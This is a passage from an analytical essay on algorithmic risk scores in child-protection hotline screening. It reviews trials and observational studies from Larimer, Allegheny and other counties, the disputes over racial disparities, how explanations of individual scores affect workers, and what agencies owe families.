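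Unlike Larimer's workers, Northampton's supervisors did more for high-scoring children, perhaps partly because they used the score at a later stage. A hotline team can only decide whether to send someone, while staff who oversee an investigation can arrange treatment for a parent or ask for a placement.

Fewer reports could mean that homes have become safer, but extra placements could also reduce reports directly. Suppose that callers would have reported 40 of 100 high-risk children again if all of them had stayed at home. If the score leads workers to place 10 of these children in foster care, and nobody reports those 10, the expected number falls to 36 even though no parent has changed. The placed children may be safer, but the drop in reports doesn't show that. Some families also received extra services, which could have helped them in a way that placement would not.

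Removal can protect a child from a violent parent, but it also takes her away from her siblings, school and friends. A rise in placements doesn't by itself show that children are better off, because the count includes children who could have stayed home with more help as well as those who needed to leave.

In Larimer, by contrast, Grimon and Mills found no significant change in removals or new referrals. Their trial had only about a 1 in 5 chance of detecting a 15% change in removals, so it could easily have missed one. New referrals also depend on who is watching the child. Reports from the police, which agencies substantiate relatively often, fell by 12.5%, while reports from teachers and other school staff rose by 7.6%, though neither change was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills prefer hospital records because they do not depend on somebody's decision to call the hotline.

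### Evidence from studies without random assignment

In another large western county, a technical limitation meant the case management system could display scores in the morning screening meetings but not in the afternoon ones, which created a comparison close to an experiment. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) compared the two using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 and a *difference-in-differences* method, which subtracts the change in the afternoon meetings from the change in the morning ones.

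For example, suppose morning teams investigated 50% of low-risk reports before the tool's launch and 44% afterwards, while afternoon teams went from 48% to 46%. The morning rate fell by six percentage points and the afternoon rate by two, so the tool's estimated effect is a reduction of four points. This estimate is right only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

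The effects were small. Morning teams with the score screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the families they screened in to a less intrusive assessment. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change, and the effects faded after the first months. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that office routines and workers' discretion limited the tool's influence. Workers may also have learned from the scores in morning meetings and applied the lessons in the afternoon. The difference between the meetings would then shrink even if the tool still affected decisions in both.

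The study measured decisions, so it cannot show whether the families the morning teams did not select for investigation were safe. It does suggest that a score can spare some low-risk families an investigation, a benefit that hospital records would not show.

Some agencies use predictive models after an investigation has begun. In 2024 Eiermann analysed records from 121 counties in eight states. After agencies adopted these tools, the incidence of confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1%, mainly because of children at relatively low risk. Investigators may have prevented some maltreatment, but low scores may also have made them less ready to confirm it. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, Eiermann also found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments, smaller racial gaps, and possibly more intervention in poor families. They also cite a 2022 study by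 Parker and colleagues of counties within one state. After the introduction of predictive models, investigations of poorer families increased in some counties, while disparities shrank in others.

Allegheny's first impact evaluation, by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, compared decisions before and after the tool's August 2016 launch. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published it as *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). The evaluators used *interrupted time series analysis*, which extends the earlier trend past the launch and checks whether the later figures depart from it. Other changes at the same time can produce a false result, and the evaluators list some that came with the tool. They found a smaller racial gap in one of the county's decisions, but they probably had too few cases to detect changes in screeners' consistency within particular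 race or age groups. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that such methods are less robust than a randomised trial.

None of these before-and-after results shows whether an investigation helps the child. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) studies this question with a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares families just above and just below the score at which the default becomes "investigate". The two groups have almost the same predicted risk, but the agency is more likely to investigate families above the threshold. If the children's health later differs, the investigation is the most likely reason.

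In the two months after the referral, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive health care than those just below it. The pattern was similar for boys and girls and across racial and age groups. The researchers concluded that the investigation itself, rather than removal or a parent's arrest, improved the children's health. This makes the Larimer result more believable, because better choices about whom to investigate can protect children only if investigations do.

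The result also supports a default for high scores more strongly than the Larimer calculation does. But it applies only to children with scores close to the threshold, and two months is a short time. Investigations also made it more likely that a parent went to jail. Jailing a violent parent may have protected the child, but jailing the only parent at home for an offence unrelated to the child may have caused a new kind of harm that a count of injuries would not include.

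The table lists these studies, along with a study of racial gaps in Allegheny by Rittenhouse and colleagues.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Randomised households in Larimer, with and without a score | Harm index down 0.05 standard deviations, investigation rate unchanged |
| Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman | Randomised teams and days in Douglas County | Slightly shorter discussions, some change in investigation rates |
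| Baron and colleagues | Randomised access for supervisors in Northampton | More placements and services at highest risk, fewer later reports |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Morning and afternoon meetings in a western county | Fewer low-risk families investigated, fading over time |
| Eiermann | Adoption of tools for investigations, in 121 counties | Confirmed maltreatment down about 1% |
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince) | Allegheny before and after the launch | Smaller racial gap in one decision |
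| Rittenhouse and colleagues (2025) | Children just above and just below a default threshold | Fewer injuries, more preventive care, more parents jailed |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) | Black and white children in Allegheny, before and after the launch | Smaller gaps in investigations and removals |

### The dispute over race

More than half of the referrals in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although 13.5% of residents are Black. Nationally, Black children are 88% more likely than white children to have an investigation during childhood. Poverty and other risks explain some of these differences. But Michigan research cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Economists call this kind of difference an *unwarranted disparity*.

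The Allegheny tool's critics and its developers have mostly compared different things, although their claims about race appear to contradict each other. In the Associated Press investigation, a team from Carnegie Mellon University reported that in its first years the algorithm flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for a "mandatory" neglect investigation. This finding concerns the algorithm's output before workers make any decision. The team also found that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. County officials replied that workers can always override the tool.

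That reply is relevant, since a flag does not by itself send an investigator. But overriding scores reduces a racial gap only if workers do it more often to spare Black families than white ones. The one-third figure does not show which families benefited from the disagreements.

Cheng and colleagues (2022), a different team from Cheng and Chouldechova, compared workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made without them. Haim and Vaithianathan cite the paper as evidence that frontline staff may mitigate the algorithm's recommendations. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical because the county never intended the tool to work alone. The objection is fair if the question is whether introducing the tool made the county's decisions more unequal. It is less convincing if the county is deciding whether to make the score harder to override, because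 that change would give the algorithm's own recommendations more weight.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers' decisions before and after the tool's launch, using referrals from 2010 to 2020. They study the less serious reports, mostly of neglect, which screeners can choose not to investigate. Before the launch, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Among reports that would have received the same score, the gap was 6 points. After the launch, the overall gap was 3.3 points smaller than the researchers would have expected without the tool, and the gap at the same score was 3.1 points smaller.

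Both sides can therefore be right. If the gap in workers' decisions was 11 points without the tool and about 8 points with it, the tool reduced inequality in practice, even though the algorithm alone could have had a wider gap than either. In the ACLU's audit of a later version, for example, the gap in high-risk flags was 13 percentage points. That figure uses a different measure and covers different years, so it isn't directly comparable, but it shows that the gap in workers' decisions can shrink while they use an algorithm with unequal recommendations.

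A racial gap in investigations can shrink because an agency investigates fewer Black families or more white ones. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group, accepts on its blog (NCCPR, 2019) that racial disparities fell at one decision point in the county's first evaluation, but says it happened in "the worst possible" way. Some evidence fits the concern that the county reduced inequality by investigating more families. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the change was concentrated among high-risk reports. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff investigated a larger share of the reports that deserved a high-risk flag after the tool's launch than before it. If that rate rose overall while the racial gap shrank, it must have risen more for white children, provided the mix of reports stayed about the same.

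Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the white children needed those investigations. If the county had previously overlooked real danger in white families, the extra investigations protected children and made the treatment of the two groups fairer. If the investigations were unnecessary, the county made treatment more equal by intruding on more people. The injury results near the default threshold favour the first interpretation for at least some families, but they do not show that every extra investigation was worthwhile.

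Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the racial gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. One of their two methods used serious abuse reports as a control group. State law requires the county to investigate all of these reports, with or without the tool, so a general change in how courts treated Black and white families should have affected them too. The control group makes the result stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but records of serious reports went back only to 2015.

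The size of the fall is still surprising, because in the Michigan research call screeners accounted for at most 19% of the unwarranted disparity in placements, and later decisions accounted for the rest. Allegheny's investigators do not see the score, so the tool can affect removals mainly by changing which families they visit. Michigan may differ from Allegheny, and the two studies measured disparities differently. But if investigators and judges usually account for more of the disparity than screeners do, a hotline tool is unlikely to remove nearly half the gap in every county.

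Rittenhouse and colleagues examined whether the tool benefited both Black and white children. They counted investigations without a removal as false positives, and screened-out children whom courts later removed as false negatives. Both error rates fell for both groups after the tool's launch. The researchers regard this as evidence that the tool made screening fairer without making either group less safe.

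This evidence is weaker than it seems because the model predicts removal. Workers who follow the score more closely will tend to look more accurate when accuracy is measured by removals, even if the score is a poor guide to which children are suffering. An investigation also counts as a mistake if it led to drug treatment for a mother who kept her child. If courts remove Black children too readily, the investigations that led to unnecessary removals are counted as correct.

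Grimon and Mills could make all three comparisons in Larimer, but only 170 of their 4,681 children were Black. Workers without the score were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child, compared with about 7 points for workers who had it. If the algorithm had decided alone, the gap would have been larger than it was for workers using the score, and Hispanic children and children from low-income families would have been investigated more often than they were by workers without it. This pattern would reconcile the two sides in Allegheny.

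The results for Black children are inconclusive, however. The overall reduction of 13 points was not statistically significant. The clearest change was among children with below-median scores, where the gap fell from about 43 points to about 2, but some of the groups in that comparison had as few as 23 Black children. The reduction among children with below-median scores was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analyzed the data as they had registered in advance.

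They also found that when workers had the score, differences in the harm index between Black and other children, Hispanic and non-Hispanic children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families were 55% to 82% smaller. None of these reductions was statistically significant on its own. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four together, but the researchers withdrew it after tracing it to a problem with a software command. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the tool did not greatly worsen inequality, and weaker evidence that the tool reduced it. In Northampton, Baron and colleagues also found no evidence that access to the score widened racial disparities.

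### Who built the tools and who evaluated them

Much of this research comes from the tools' developers or people who work with them. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who led the development of Allegheny's tool, wrote the 2026 study of its effect on racial gaps with a third author. Vaithianathan also wrote the study of morning and afternoon meetings with one co-author, and Stanford Law School partly funded that study.

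Grimon and Mills did not build the Larimer tool, and a research centre at Princeton paid for their project. But the trial was part of the developers' own research programme, and Vaithianathan's team supplied the scores and ran the software that assigned families to the two groups. The trial has some protection against bias because the researchers registered their main outcomes in advance and the hospital data came from the state's hospital association. The errors in the assignment software made the estimates less certain, but the researchers disclosed the errors and tested how much they mattered.

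Allegheny County commissioned the first evaluation of its tool. According to the county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), Stanford University won the contract for the impact study, and a consultancy, Hornby Zeller Associates, won the one to evaluate how the county had introduced the tool. The same partnership of public and private funders paid for the tool's development and its evaluation. Outside researchers did the work, but the county and its funders had an interest in the findings.

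The Northampton trial looks more independent, but Baron's website lists a separate paper he wrote with Mills, who helped evaluate the Larimer tool, and Putnam-Hornstein, who helped develop Allegheny's. Such connections are common in a small field and do not show that anyone distorted a result, but they make several favourable studies less independent of one another than a reader would assume from their number.

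The critics also have commitments, as the ACLU and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform both campaign on behalf of families and opposed these tools before much of the trial evidence existed. An outside team could settle more of the dispute by repeating the Larimer trial in a county with many more Black families. The team would need to control the assignment of families itself, register in advance how it would combine the hospital visits, and follow the children long enough to learn whether those whom workers left at home stayed safe.

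## Does explaining each score help the people who use it?

Larimer County's workers probably protected more children when they could see the score, even though nobody told them why a child scored high or low. An explanation might have helped them further, depending on what it explained. An agency can give workers four kinds of information, shown here for the invented ten-month-old girl whose half-brother a court once removed.

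| Information | In the girl's case |
|---|---|
| What the model predicts, and from what | Removal within two years, from earlier referrals, her age and any removal of a sibling |
| How accurate it is, and for whom | How many past children with her score courts removed, and whether the rate also holds for families new to the county |
| Why she got this score | How much each of the three facts added |
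| What would change the score | Without the half-brother's removal, her chance would be 9% instead of 21% |

An agency can teach workers about the model's inputs and accuracy once, in training, but software has to work out the reasons for a score, and what would change it, separately for each child.

### Splitting a score into contributions

A weighted sum splits exactly into its parts. The girl's sum of −1.3 is the intercept plus 1.2 for her earlier referrals, 0.5 for her age and 1.0 for the half-brother's removal, but her percentage chance of removal does not split into a fixed amount for each factor.

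These figures compare the girl with a child for whom every feature is zero. Explanatory software often compares her with the average child instead. Suppose referred children average two earlier referrals, 10% are under one, and 5% have a sibling whom a court removed. Each contribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the girl's value and the average.

| | Girl | Average | Weight | Contribution |
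|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier referrals | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Child under one | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Sibling once removed | 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Total | | | | 1.80 |

The average child's sum is −3.1, and adding 1.80 gives the girl's −1.3. Both splits are correct, but her referrals contribute most in the first and least in the second. A worker who wants the "main reason" for a score therefore has to know what the software is comparing the child with. If the comparison is with the average child, one earlier referral would raise a child's sum but still be shown as a contribution of −0.4, because one is fewer than average.

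More complex models have no such natural split. Suppose a model adds 1.5 if a child is under one and a sibling has been in foster care, but nothing if only one of these is true. If the facts are counted one at a time, whichever comes second gets all the credit for the 1.5. A widely used method called SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, averages the credit over every possible order and gives each fact 0.75. A worker who reads that figure would expect the sum to be 0.75 lower for an older child, when it would be 1.5 lower. A list with one number per fact can therefore only approximate how such a model behaves. With a hundred facts there are too many orders to try, so programs usually estimate the average, although exact shortcuts exist for some models, such as decision trees.

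### What Larimer's screeners preferred

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes explanations that the researchers built for Larimer's screeners. The researchers included Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the county's model. They first watched three teams, 19 screeners and supervisors in all, decide old referrals with only the score to help them. One team said, "Wish we knew how we got to the score." Alexandra Zytek later told MIT News that being handed a number from 1 to 20 and told to work with it "can be a bit challenging".

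The researchers designed five displays and dropped one before the main test. The dropped display showed past cases with similar records, and screeners feared it would encourage them to judge new cases by their resemblance to old ones. Thirteen screeners and 12 data or social scientists then tried the other four. Each participant received up to seven callers' reports with scores, decided whether to screen them in, and marked which displays had helped. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and the scientists completed 75.

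| Display | What it showed | Helpful to screeners | Helpful to scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | Each fact's contribution to the score | 91.8% of cases | 90.7% |
| Factor Distributions | Past children with the same score, and how many courts removed | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | The new score if the user changed some facts | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor Importance | Which facts matter most to the model in general | 0% | 0% |

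The preference for contributions is clear, but the design of the test favoured them. Case-Specific Details was the page that opened by default, and the researchers asked after every case what had helped. Someone who has learned which facts affect the score has little reason to look them up again for the next child. Screeners had suggested using the two general displays in training, so the low ratings of these displays do not show that the information is useless.

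Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and could hardly have done so. The callers' reports were real, with the names changed, but a program had generated the families' records to protect their privacy. No real child matched both the report and the record, so nobody could check a decision against what happened later.

The study's researchers classified 41 reasons that screeners gave for trusting a score. Thirteen were that the score or its explanation matched the screener's own view, and five concerned how many facts the display listed, such as "very few risk factors". Neither is a good reason to trust a score, because a score can match a screener's view when that view is wrong, and the length of the list depends partly on how many overlapping features the developers created. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review, argues that researchers should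 measure reliance as behaviour, separately from trust. This supports treating Sibyl's results as evidence about what screeners liked.

### What Allegheny's workers asked for

Allegheny's workers had used their tool for about five years when Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) discussed ten possible changes to it with 12 screeners and supervisors for *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*. No one saw all ten ideas, and for some the researchers wanted suggestions instead of ratings.

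| Idea | Workers who expected it to help |
|---|---|
| Let workers choose which people and facts the tool counts | 8 of 8 |
| List what the tool did and did not consider | 6 of 8 |
| Point out facts the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their past decisions | 4 of 6 |

The workers saw mostly sketches, so they were predicting what would help them. Their comments are more informative than the counts. One screener said that knowing a mother was on her fourth referral would tell her little, because all four callers might have reported the same incident. She would want to read the reports. A list of how much each factor contributed to the score could still help her find the right ones, which the score alone cannot do.

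Another screener wanted only "a general idea of where the score comes from", meaning its data sources. The county could provide this with almost no extra work, since it already publishes the features.

Workers were less interested in a curve showing how uncertain the score was. Two supervisors said they would just read off its peak. More workers liked the idea of a warning that a case was unusual or that records were missing. One recalled a child with serious behavioural problems who had received treatment in another county. The score was low because the tool had no record of the treatment, and staff had to screen the referral in anyway. With such a warning, a worker would know that the model is less accurate for the case she is deciding.

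The sharpest disagreement was over showing similar cases. Some workers thought it would make decisions more consistent, but one supervisor objected, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." That objection applies equally to the score, which is also based on what happened to other families. A better objection is that the sketch showed only three similar cases. If children like this one have a 14% chance of removal, there is a 64% chance that courts removed none of the three (0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86). A worker who saw those cases could easily conclude that the risk is negligible. The removal rate among children with the same score would be more informative.

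All five workers the researchers asked about it agreed that the tool predicts a different, less immediate risk than the one they assess. Even a clear list of what contributed to the score cannot correct that mismatch. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* adds that workers with different goals may need different explanations. For example, a supervisor who has to justify an override needs to know what raised the score, while a screener still on the phone needs to know what to ask the caller.

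### The case for models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, while a user given one that sometimes fails to match cannot tell whether it is right about a particular case. Rudin also disputed the belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for records with meaningful features. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use.

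Rudin's argument against black-box models depends on how their accuracy compares with that of simpler models on the same cases. If a black box found many more endangered children, an agency could reasonably accept an imperfect explanation of its scores. In Allegheny, the LASSO predicted as well as the more complicated methods, so the argument seems sound for that county's data.

But a weighted sum can also confuse its users. Larimer's model is a LASSO too, and Zytek and colleagues found that its features caused much of the confusion. One feature gave the child's age in years, while others recorded whether the child was under one or between one and three, so the display could show a large contribution for an age group and none for age. One participant was puzzled that missing birth dates for two parents appeared to lower the risk. The researchers combined overlapping features by adding their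 contributions, which is valid for a weighted sum, and replaced "true" and "false" with plain statements. They also cut the display to the ten largest contributions, with an option to see the rest. The shorter list is easier to read, but its contributions no longer add up to the score.

A worker would therefore benefit more from a model with perhaps 15 clearly worded facts than from a LASSO with 126. The choice depends on how much accuracy the county would lose by using the shorter model. The ACLU's audit suggests that the loss might be small, since removing whole groups of features lowered the AUC by only 0.002, but the auditors did not cut the model down to 15. In California, a predictive model did much better than a checklist, but nobody had fitted the checklist to the same records and outcome, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy a short model would lose.

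### When an explanation misleads

Larimer's screeners asked for displays showing what could change about a child to reduce the risk. The model cannot provide this because it learned which records tend to precede removal, not what causes harm. The ACLU's audit found that a record of public mental health or drug treatment can raise a score. A what-if display could therefore show a lower score if a mother had never sought treatment, and a worker who took this as advice would discourage treatment that might protect her child. One of Allegheny's screeners similarly said that a parent who keeps up with medical care should not look worse for it.

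The screeners who tried Sibyl recognised this danger in the Sandbox and suggested that supervisors use it to review decisions afterwards. The contributions display has a milder form of the same problem. It labels facts that lower the score "protective factors", a phrase screeners normally use for things that keep a child safe, such as a trusted adult. A missing birth date can lower the score without protecting anyone, perhaps because it is more common among families the county knows little about. "Lowers the score" would be less familiar to screeners but more accurate.

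An explanation can also make a wrong score more convincing, though the direct evidence for this comes from other fields. Kawakami and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations led people to follow an algorithm despite large errors they might otherwise have noticed. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares two kinds of decision support for industrial tasks, cites research linking over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. In its own experiment, people reported whether they would rely on the software again, so the results don't show how people behave when the software is wrong.

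Nobody seems to have tested this danger with child-welfare workers. In the Sibyl study, one of the scientists used the score to justify screening a case out without exploring the factors in detail. The scientists reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. Experience may therefore offer some protection, but both figures are self-reported.

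An explanation should help with at least one kind of error. When Allegheny's software wrongly counted some families' earlier referrals as zero, the screener saw only a score that was too low. In the invented example, this fault would remove 1.2 from the girl's sum and reduce her chance of removal from 21% to about 8%. If the display had shown "earlier referrals: 0", a screener with a file containing three would have seen the fault at once. A list of the values that went into the score would be enough to reveal the mistake, and the contributions would show how much it changed the score.

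Listing the facts that contributed to each score would also correct some of the false beliefs in Douglas County, where teams attributed scores to criminal records that the model did not use. But the list might also give teams better arguments for rejecting a score they dislike, because someone can usually think of a reason why a listed fact does not count in a particular case. One Allegheny supervisor expected to use the list partly to justify disagreeing with the tool.

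### Would workers manipulate the score?

Allegheny's designers told workers little about the score because they feared workers would manipulate it, and some evidence from child welfare supports that fear. Kawakami and colleagues cite a study by Saxena and colleagues in which caseworkers altered their answers in an assessment called CANS because they saw no other way to regain control of their decisions. But CANS depends on answers that caseworkers enter, while a predictive model relies mostly on existing records, which leaves fewer opportunities for manipulation.

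All eight Allegheny workers liked the idea of being able to remove people and facts from the calculation, but this would create new problems. They suggested sensible uses, such as leaving out a dead relative or a father who went to jail ten years ago and has since rebuilt his life. They also suggested safeguards, including a written reason and a report that shows the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score.

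These safeguards would discourage cheating, but even honest adjustments can make a score less useful. Developers use unadjusted scores to calculate that courts remove 14% of children who score 15. If workers delete whatever information they consider irrelevant, that figure no longer applies, and the score will tend to match the opinion it was supposed to test. Correcting a plain error, such as the inclusion of a stranger's record, doesn't cause this problem, because it produces the score the model should have given. An agency could allow such corrections and let a worker consider the father's new life when she makes her decision, without changing the score.

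### Which information has improved decisions?

No published trial appears to have compared results for children when some child-protection workers received explanations of individual scores and others did not. *Explainable AI for Screening Abuse-Related Trauma in Bangladeshi Children* (2026) describes a prototype that gives a readable reason, in Bangla, with each signal it sends to child-protection bodies. Its developers used invented cases because they considered it unethical to use the records of abused children at that stage. They tested the prototype's accuracy and calibration, but not whether the reasons would help a worker.

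The closest thing to a trial is a randomised online experiment on practice, reported in *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023). Novices practised screening referrals with a score when nothing was at stake, and they came to disagree with the score in much the same pattern as experienced workers. The novices' own explanations suggest that they learned when to rely on the score by drawing on the written accounts of each case, which the model could not use.

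This is evidence that practice changes decisions, which could matter in Allegheny, where newer screeners follow the score more closely than senior ones. It is weaker evidence that practice improves decisions. The researchers measured how people used the score because no recorded outcome in child welfare reliably shows which decision was right. Deciding more like experienced workers is an improvement only if those workers decide better, and Cheng and Chouldechova could not establish that they do.

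In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring, novices followed an AI's judgments of tutors' responses more readily than experienced tutors did. The novices were more accurate overall, but they made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. If the same happened in child protection, training new workers to disagree with a score as readily as experienced workers do could help them catch its errors but make them less accurate on average. The result comes from a single low-stakes task, so it may not hold in child protection, but it is a reason to measure both effects there.

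The best evidence from real cases supports telling workers what the model predicts, which records it uses, and how risk rises with the score. Larimer's workers knew all this and probably made better decisions with the tool. Grimon and Mills think clarity about the inputs helped workers combine the score with what they already knew. Their trial did not test this, since the same workers handled families with and without scores and had the same training throughout. In Douglas County, many caseworkers had false beliefs about the model's inputs even after three hours of training on them. General information may therefore be useful only if workers practise applying it. Hussein Mozannar and other researchers at MIT have proposed a way to do this outside child welfare. MIT News describes it as a teaching phase in which users see for themselves where a model is right and where it is wrong.

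So far, the evidence shows only that people who use risk scores like having individual scores explained. The evidence for what-if displays is even weaker, since Allegheny's workers welcomed the idea but Larimer's screeners seldom found the working version helpful. Neither result is a reason to withhold explanations, particularly if they reveal mistakes in a family's records.

An agency could cheaply test whether explanations help its screeners. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in an AI's advice. A county could run such a drill by altering some of the scores on closed referrals and giving a random half of its screeners a list of what contributed to each score. If the list helps, those screeners should catch more of the altered scores than the other half, without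 rejecting more of the correct ones.

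## What do agencies owe the workers who use a score and the families it describes?

A list of the facts behind a score might help a screener catch a mistake, but it does nothing for a mother who never hears that her family has a score. She may have a complaint even if the screener's decision is correct. One argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An official who makes an important decision about people owes them due consideration, which means looking at the facts about them that bear on the decision and giving each fact the weight it deserves.
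2. An official cannot do this without knowing which facts are affecting her decision.
3. If an opaque score settles the decision, she does not know which facts settled it.
4. Officials therefore wrong people by letting opaque scores settle important decisions about them.

Making the score more accurate would not resolve this complaint, because it is not about mistakes. Suppose a caller reports that a boy often arrives at school late and tired, and the screener is undecided until she sees a score of 17. The score is that high partly because the boy's mother spent two months in jail nine years ago. Someone who considered the mother's life since then might conclude that the jail term still matters, or that it no longer does. But nobody has considered this, because the screener does not know that the jail term affected the score.

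The argument is weaker when the score is only one consideration among several. For example, a toddler alone in a flat needs a visit whatever the score. It is also weaker when the screener knows the model's inputs, because she can then open the jail record and consider it herself. She still won't know how much the record affected the score, but people rarely know exactly how much a fact affected their own thinking. The argument therefore supports telling workers what goes into a score more strongly than it supports abandoning scores.

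Officials owe children consideration too. If a girl's file contains signs of danger that a screener would miss in a hurried search, a score that prompts the screener to reread the file helps the girl get proper consideration. An agency that gave up its score to be fair to parents might give their children less attention. How to balance fairness to parents against attention to children depends on what the decision can do to the family. An unexplained score is a much worse reason for a judge to remove a child than for a screener to send someone to the house.

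### Explanations and self-advocacy

In "The Right to Explanation" (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases that right on *informed self-advocacy*, a person's ability to represent her own interests to an institution that has power over her. People need this ability most when they cannot leave the institution. A parent cannot switch child protection agencies the way a customer can switch banks. She needs to know the rules beforehand so that she can plan around them, and the reasons for a decision afterwards so that she can contest it.

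Publishing a score's rules could discourage some mothers from seeking drug treatment, because they would learn that a record of public treatment can raise their family's score. That is a better reason to remove treatment records from the score than to hide their use, because mothers who seek treatment without knowing the rule still get the higher score.

An agency cannot reveal who called the hotline, and it may have good reason not to warn a parent before a visit. Neither of these prevents the agency from telling her, once the investigation is over, that it used a score and which records went into the score.

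The European Union's AI Act contains a legal version of this right. Article 86 lets people ask for a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, but it does not name the screening of child abuse reports. It is therefore doubtful that the right would cover a European hotline score, and it does not cover a family in Pittsburgh. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, though the EU has since changed the timetable for high-risk systems.

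### Allegheny's ethical review

Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, defended Allegheny's tool by comparing it with the alternatives. They wrote the review, which the county published, while the tool was still a proposal. They argued mainly that a county without a predictive model still has to decide which reports to investigate, and its workers still misjudge and stigmatise families. Dare and Gambrill believed predictive models made fewer errors than checklists or experienced professionals, and concluded that the tool's benefits could outweigh its drawbacks.

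A county choosing between statistical methods and expert judgment is right to compare their accuracy. Statistical methods usually match or beat experts, but not always, so the county has to test its own model before it can assume the same is true there.

Dare and Gambrill also called predictive models more transparent than the alternatives, in the sense that a county can measure a model's error rates. Those rates are useful to the agency, which probably doesn't know how often each of its screeners is wrong, but a mother can't learn from them why her family scored 17.

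They thought it mattered ethically that the county would calculate a score only after someone had called. Families cannot give meaningful consent to this use of their records, and often had no choice about supplying the information. A call still gives the county some reason to look, and a diligent screener could already open the same records. To score every child at birth, the county would have to search the records of far more families, without any report to justify it.

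Dare and Gambrill compared the tool with predictive policing when they discussed race. Police stop young Black men more often than white men and so find more offences among them, and software trained on those arrests recommends still more stops. Dare and Gambrill considered a child protection score different because it leads to a home visit, where a professional can find out how much danger there is and offer help. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because the visitor works for an agency that can ask a court to take the children, and Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey found that investigations made it more likely that a parent went to jail.

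Their approval came with conditions, some of which later researchers were able to check.

| Condition | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Train staff to interpret scores and expect errors | Most of the Allegheny workers Kawakami and colleagues met knew very little about the tool |
| Let experienced professionals use their judgment | Supervisors can override the default, but some workers felt pressure to agree |
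| Respond with help rather than punishment | Investigations near a default threshold reduced injuries but put more parents in jail |
| Monitor the tool continuously | A fault miscalculated Allegheny's scores for more than two years |

They also held that the county must not use the tool as an opportunity to cut its child protection budget, and that prediction is of little use without effective services. They compared it to diagnosing more asthma without treating it effectively. By their standard, then, the county could not settle the ethical question for good before the launch. The tool was harder to justify during the years when its scores were often wrong.

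These conditions also provide a better reply to the due consideration argument than the claim about accuracy does. If a high score leads to a visit, an investigator meets the family and can consider facts that no record contains. But if the screener closes a report because of a low score, nobody meets the child, and the only consideration the child gets is the screener's own attention to the call and the file.

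### What parents can find out

To limit stigma, Dare and Gambrill recommended showing scores only to people who had suitable training and needed them to protect children. Stigma comes from what other people think of a family, so this advice is a reason to keep the score from neighbours, schools and perhaps investigators. It does not justify keeping the score from the family, though an agency could cite it as a reason not to tell parents.

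Agencies have disagreed about whether to share scores with families. In 2022 Larimer County told the Associated Press that it planned to do so if it went ahead with its tool. Oregon refused to share scores from its own tool, which it dropped later that year.

A parent who is told only that her family's score is 17 can do little with it. She needs to know which records the agency used, because she may be the only person who can tell that one of them belongs to someone else. To have that error corrected, she would need someone to contact, a deadline for the agency's reply, and a new score. The agency would also have to reconsider any open decision that depended on the old score.

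### The disability inquiry into Allegheny's tool

Parents cannot find out on their own whether a model treats a whole group unfairly. Federal law forbids public agencies to discriminate against people with disabilities, and critics complained that Allegheny's tool might do so. The complaint is plausible because the ACLU's audit found that a record of using public behavioural health services could raise some families' scores.

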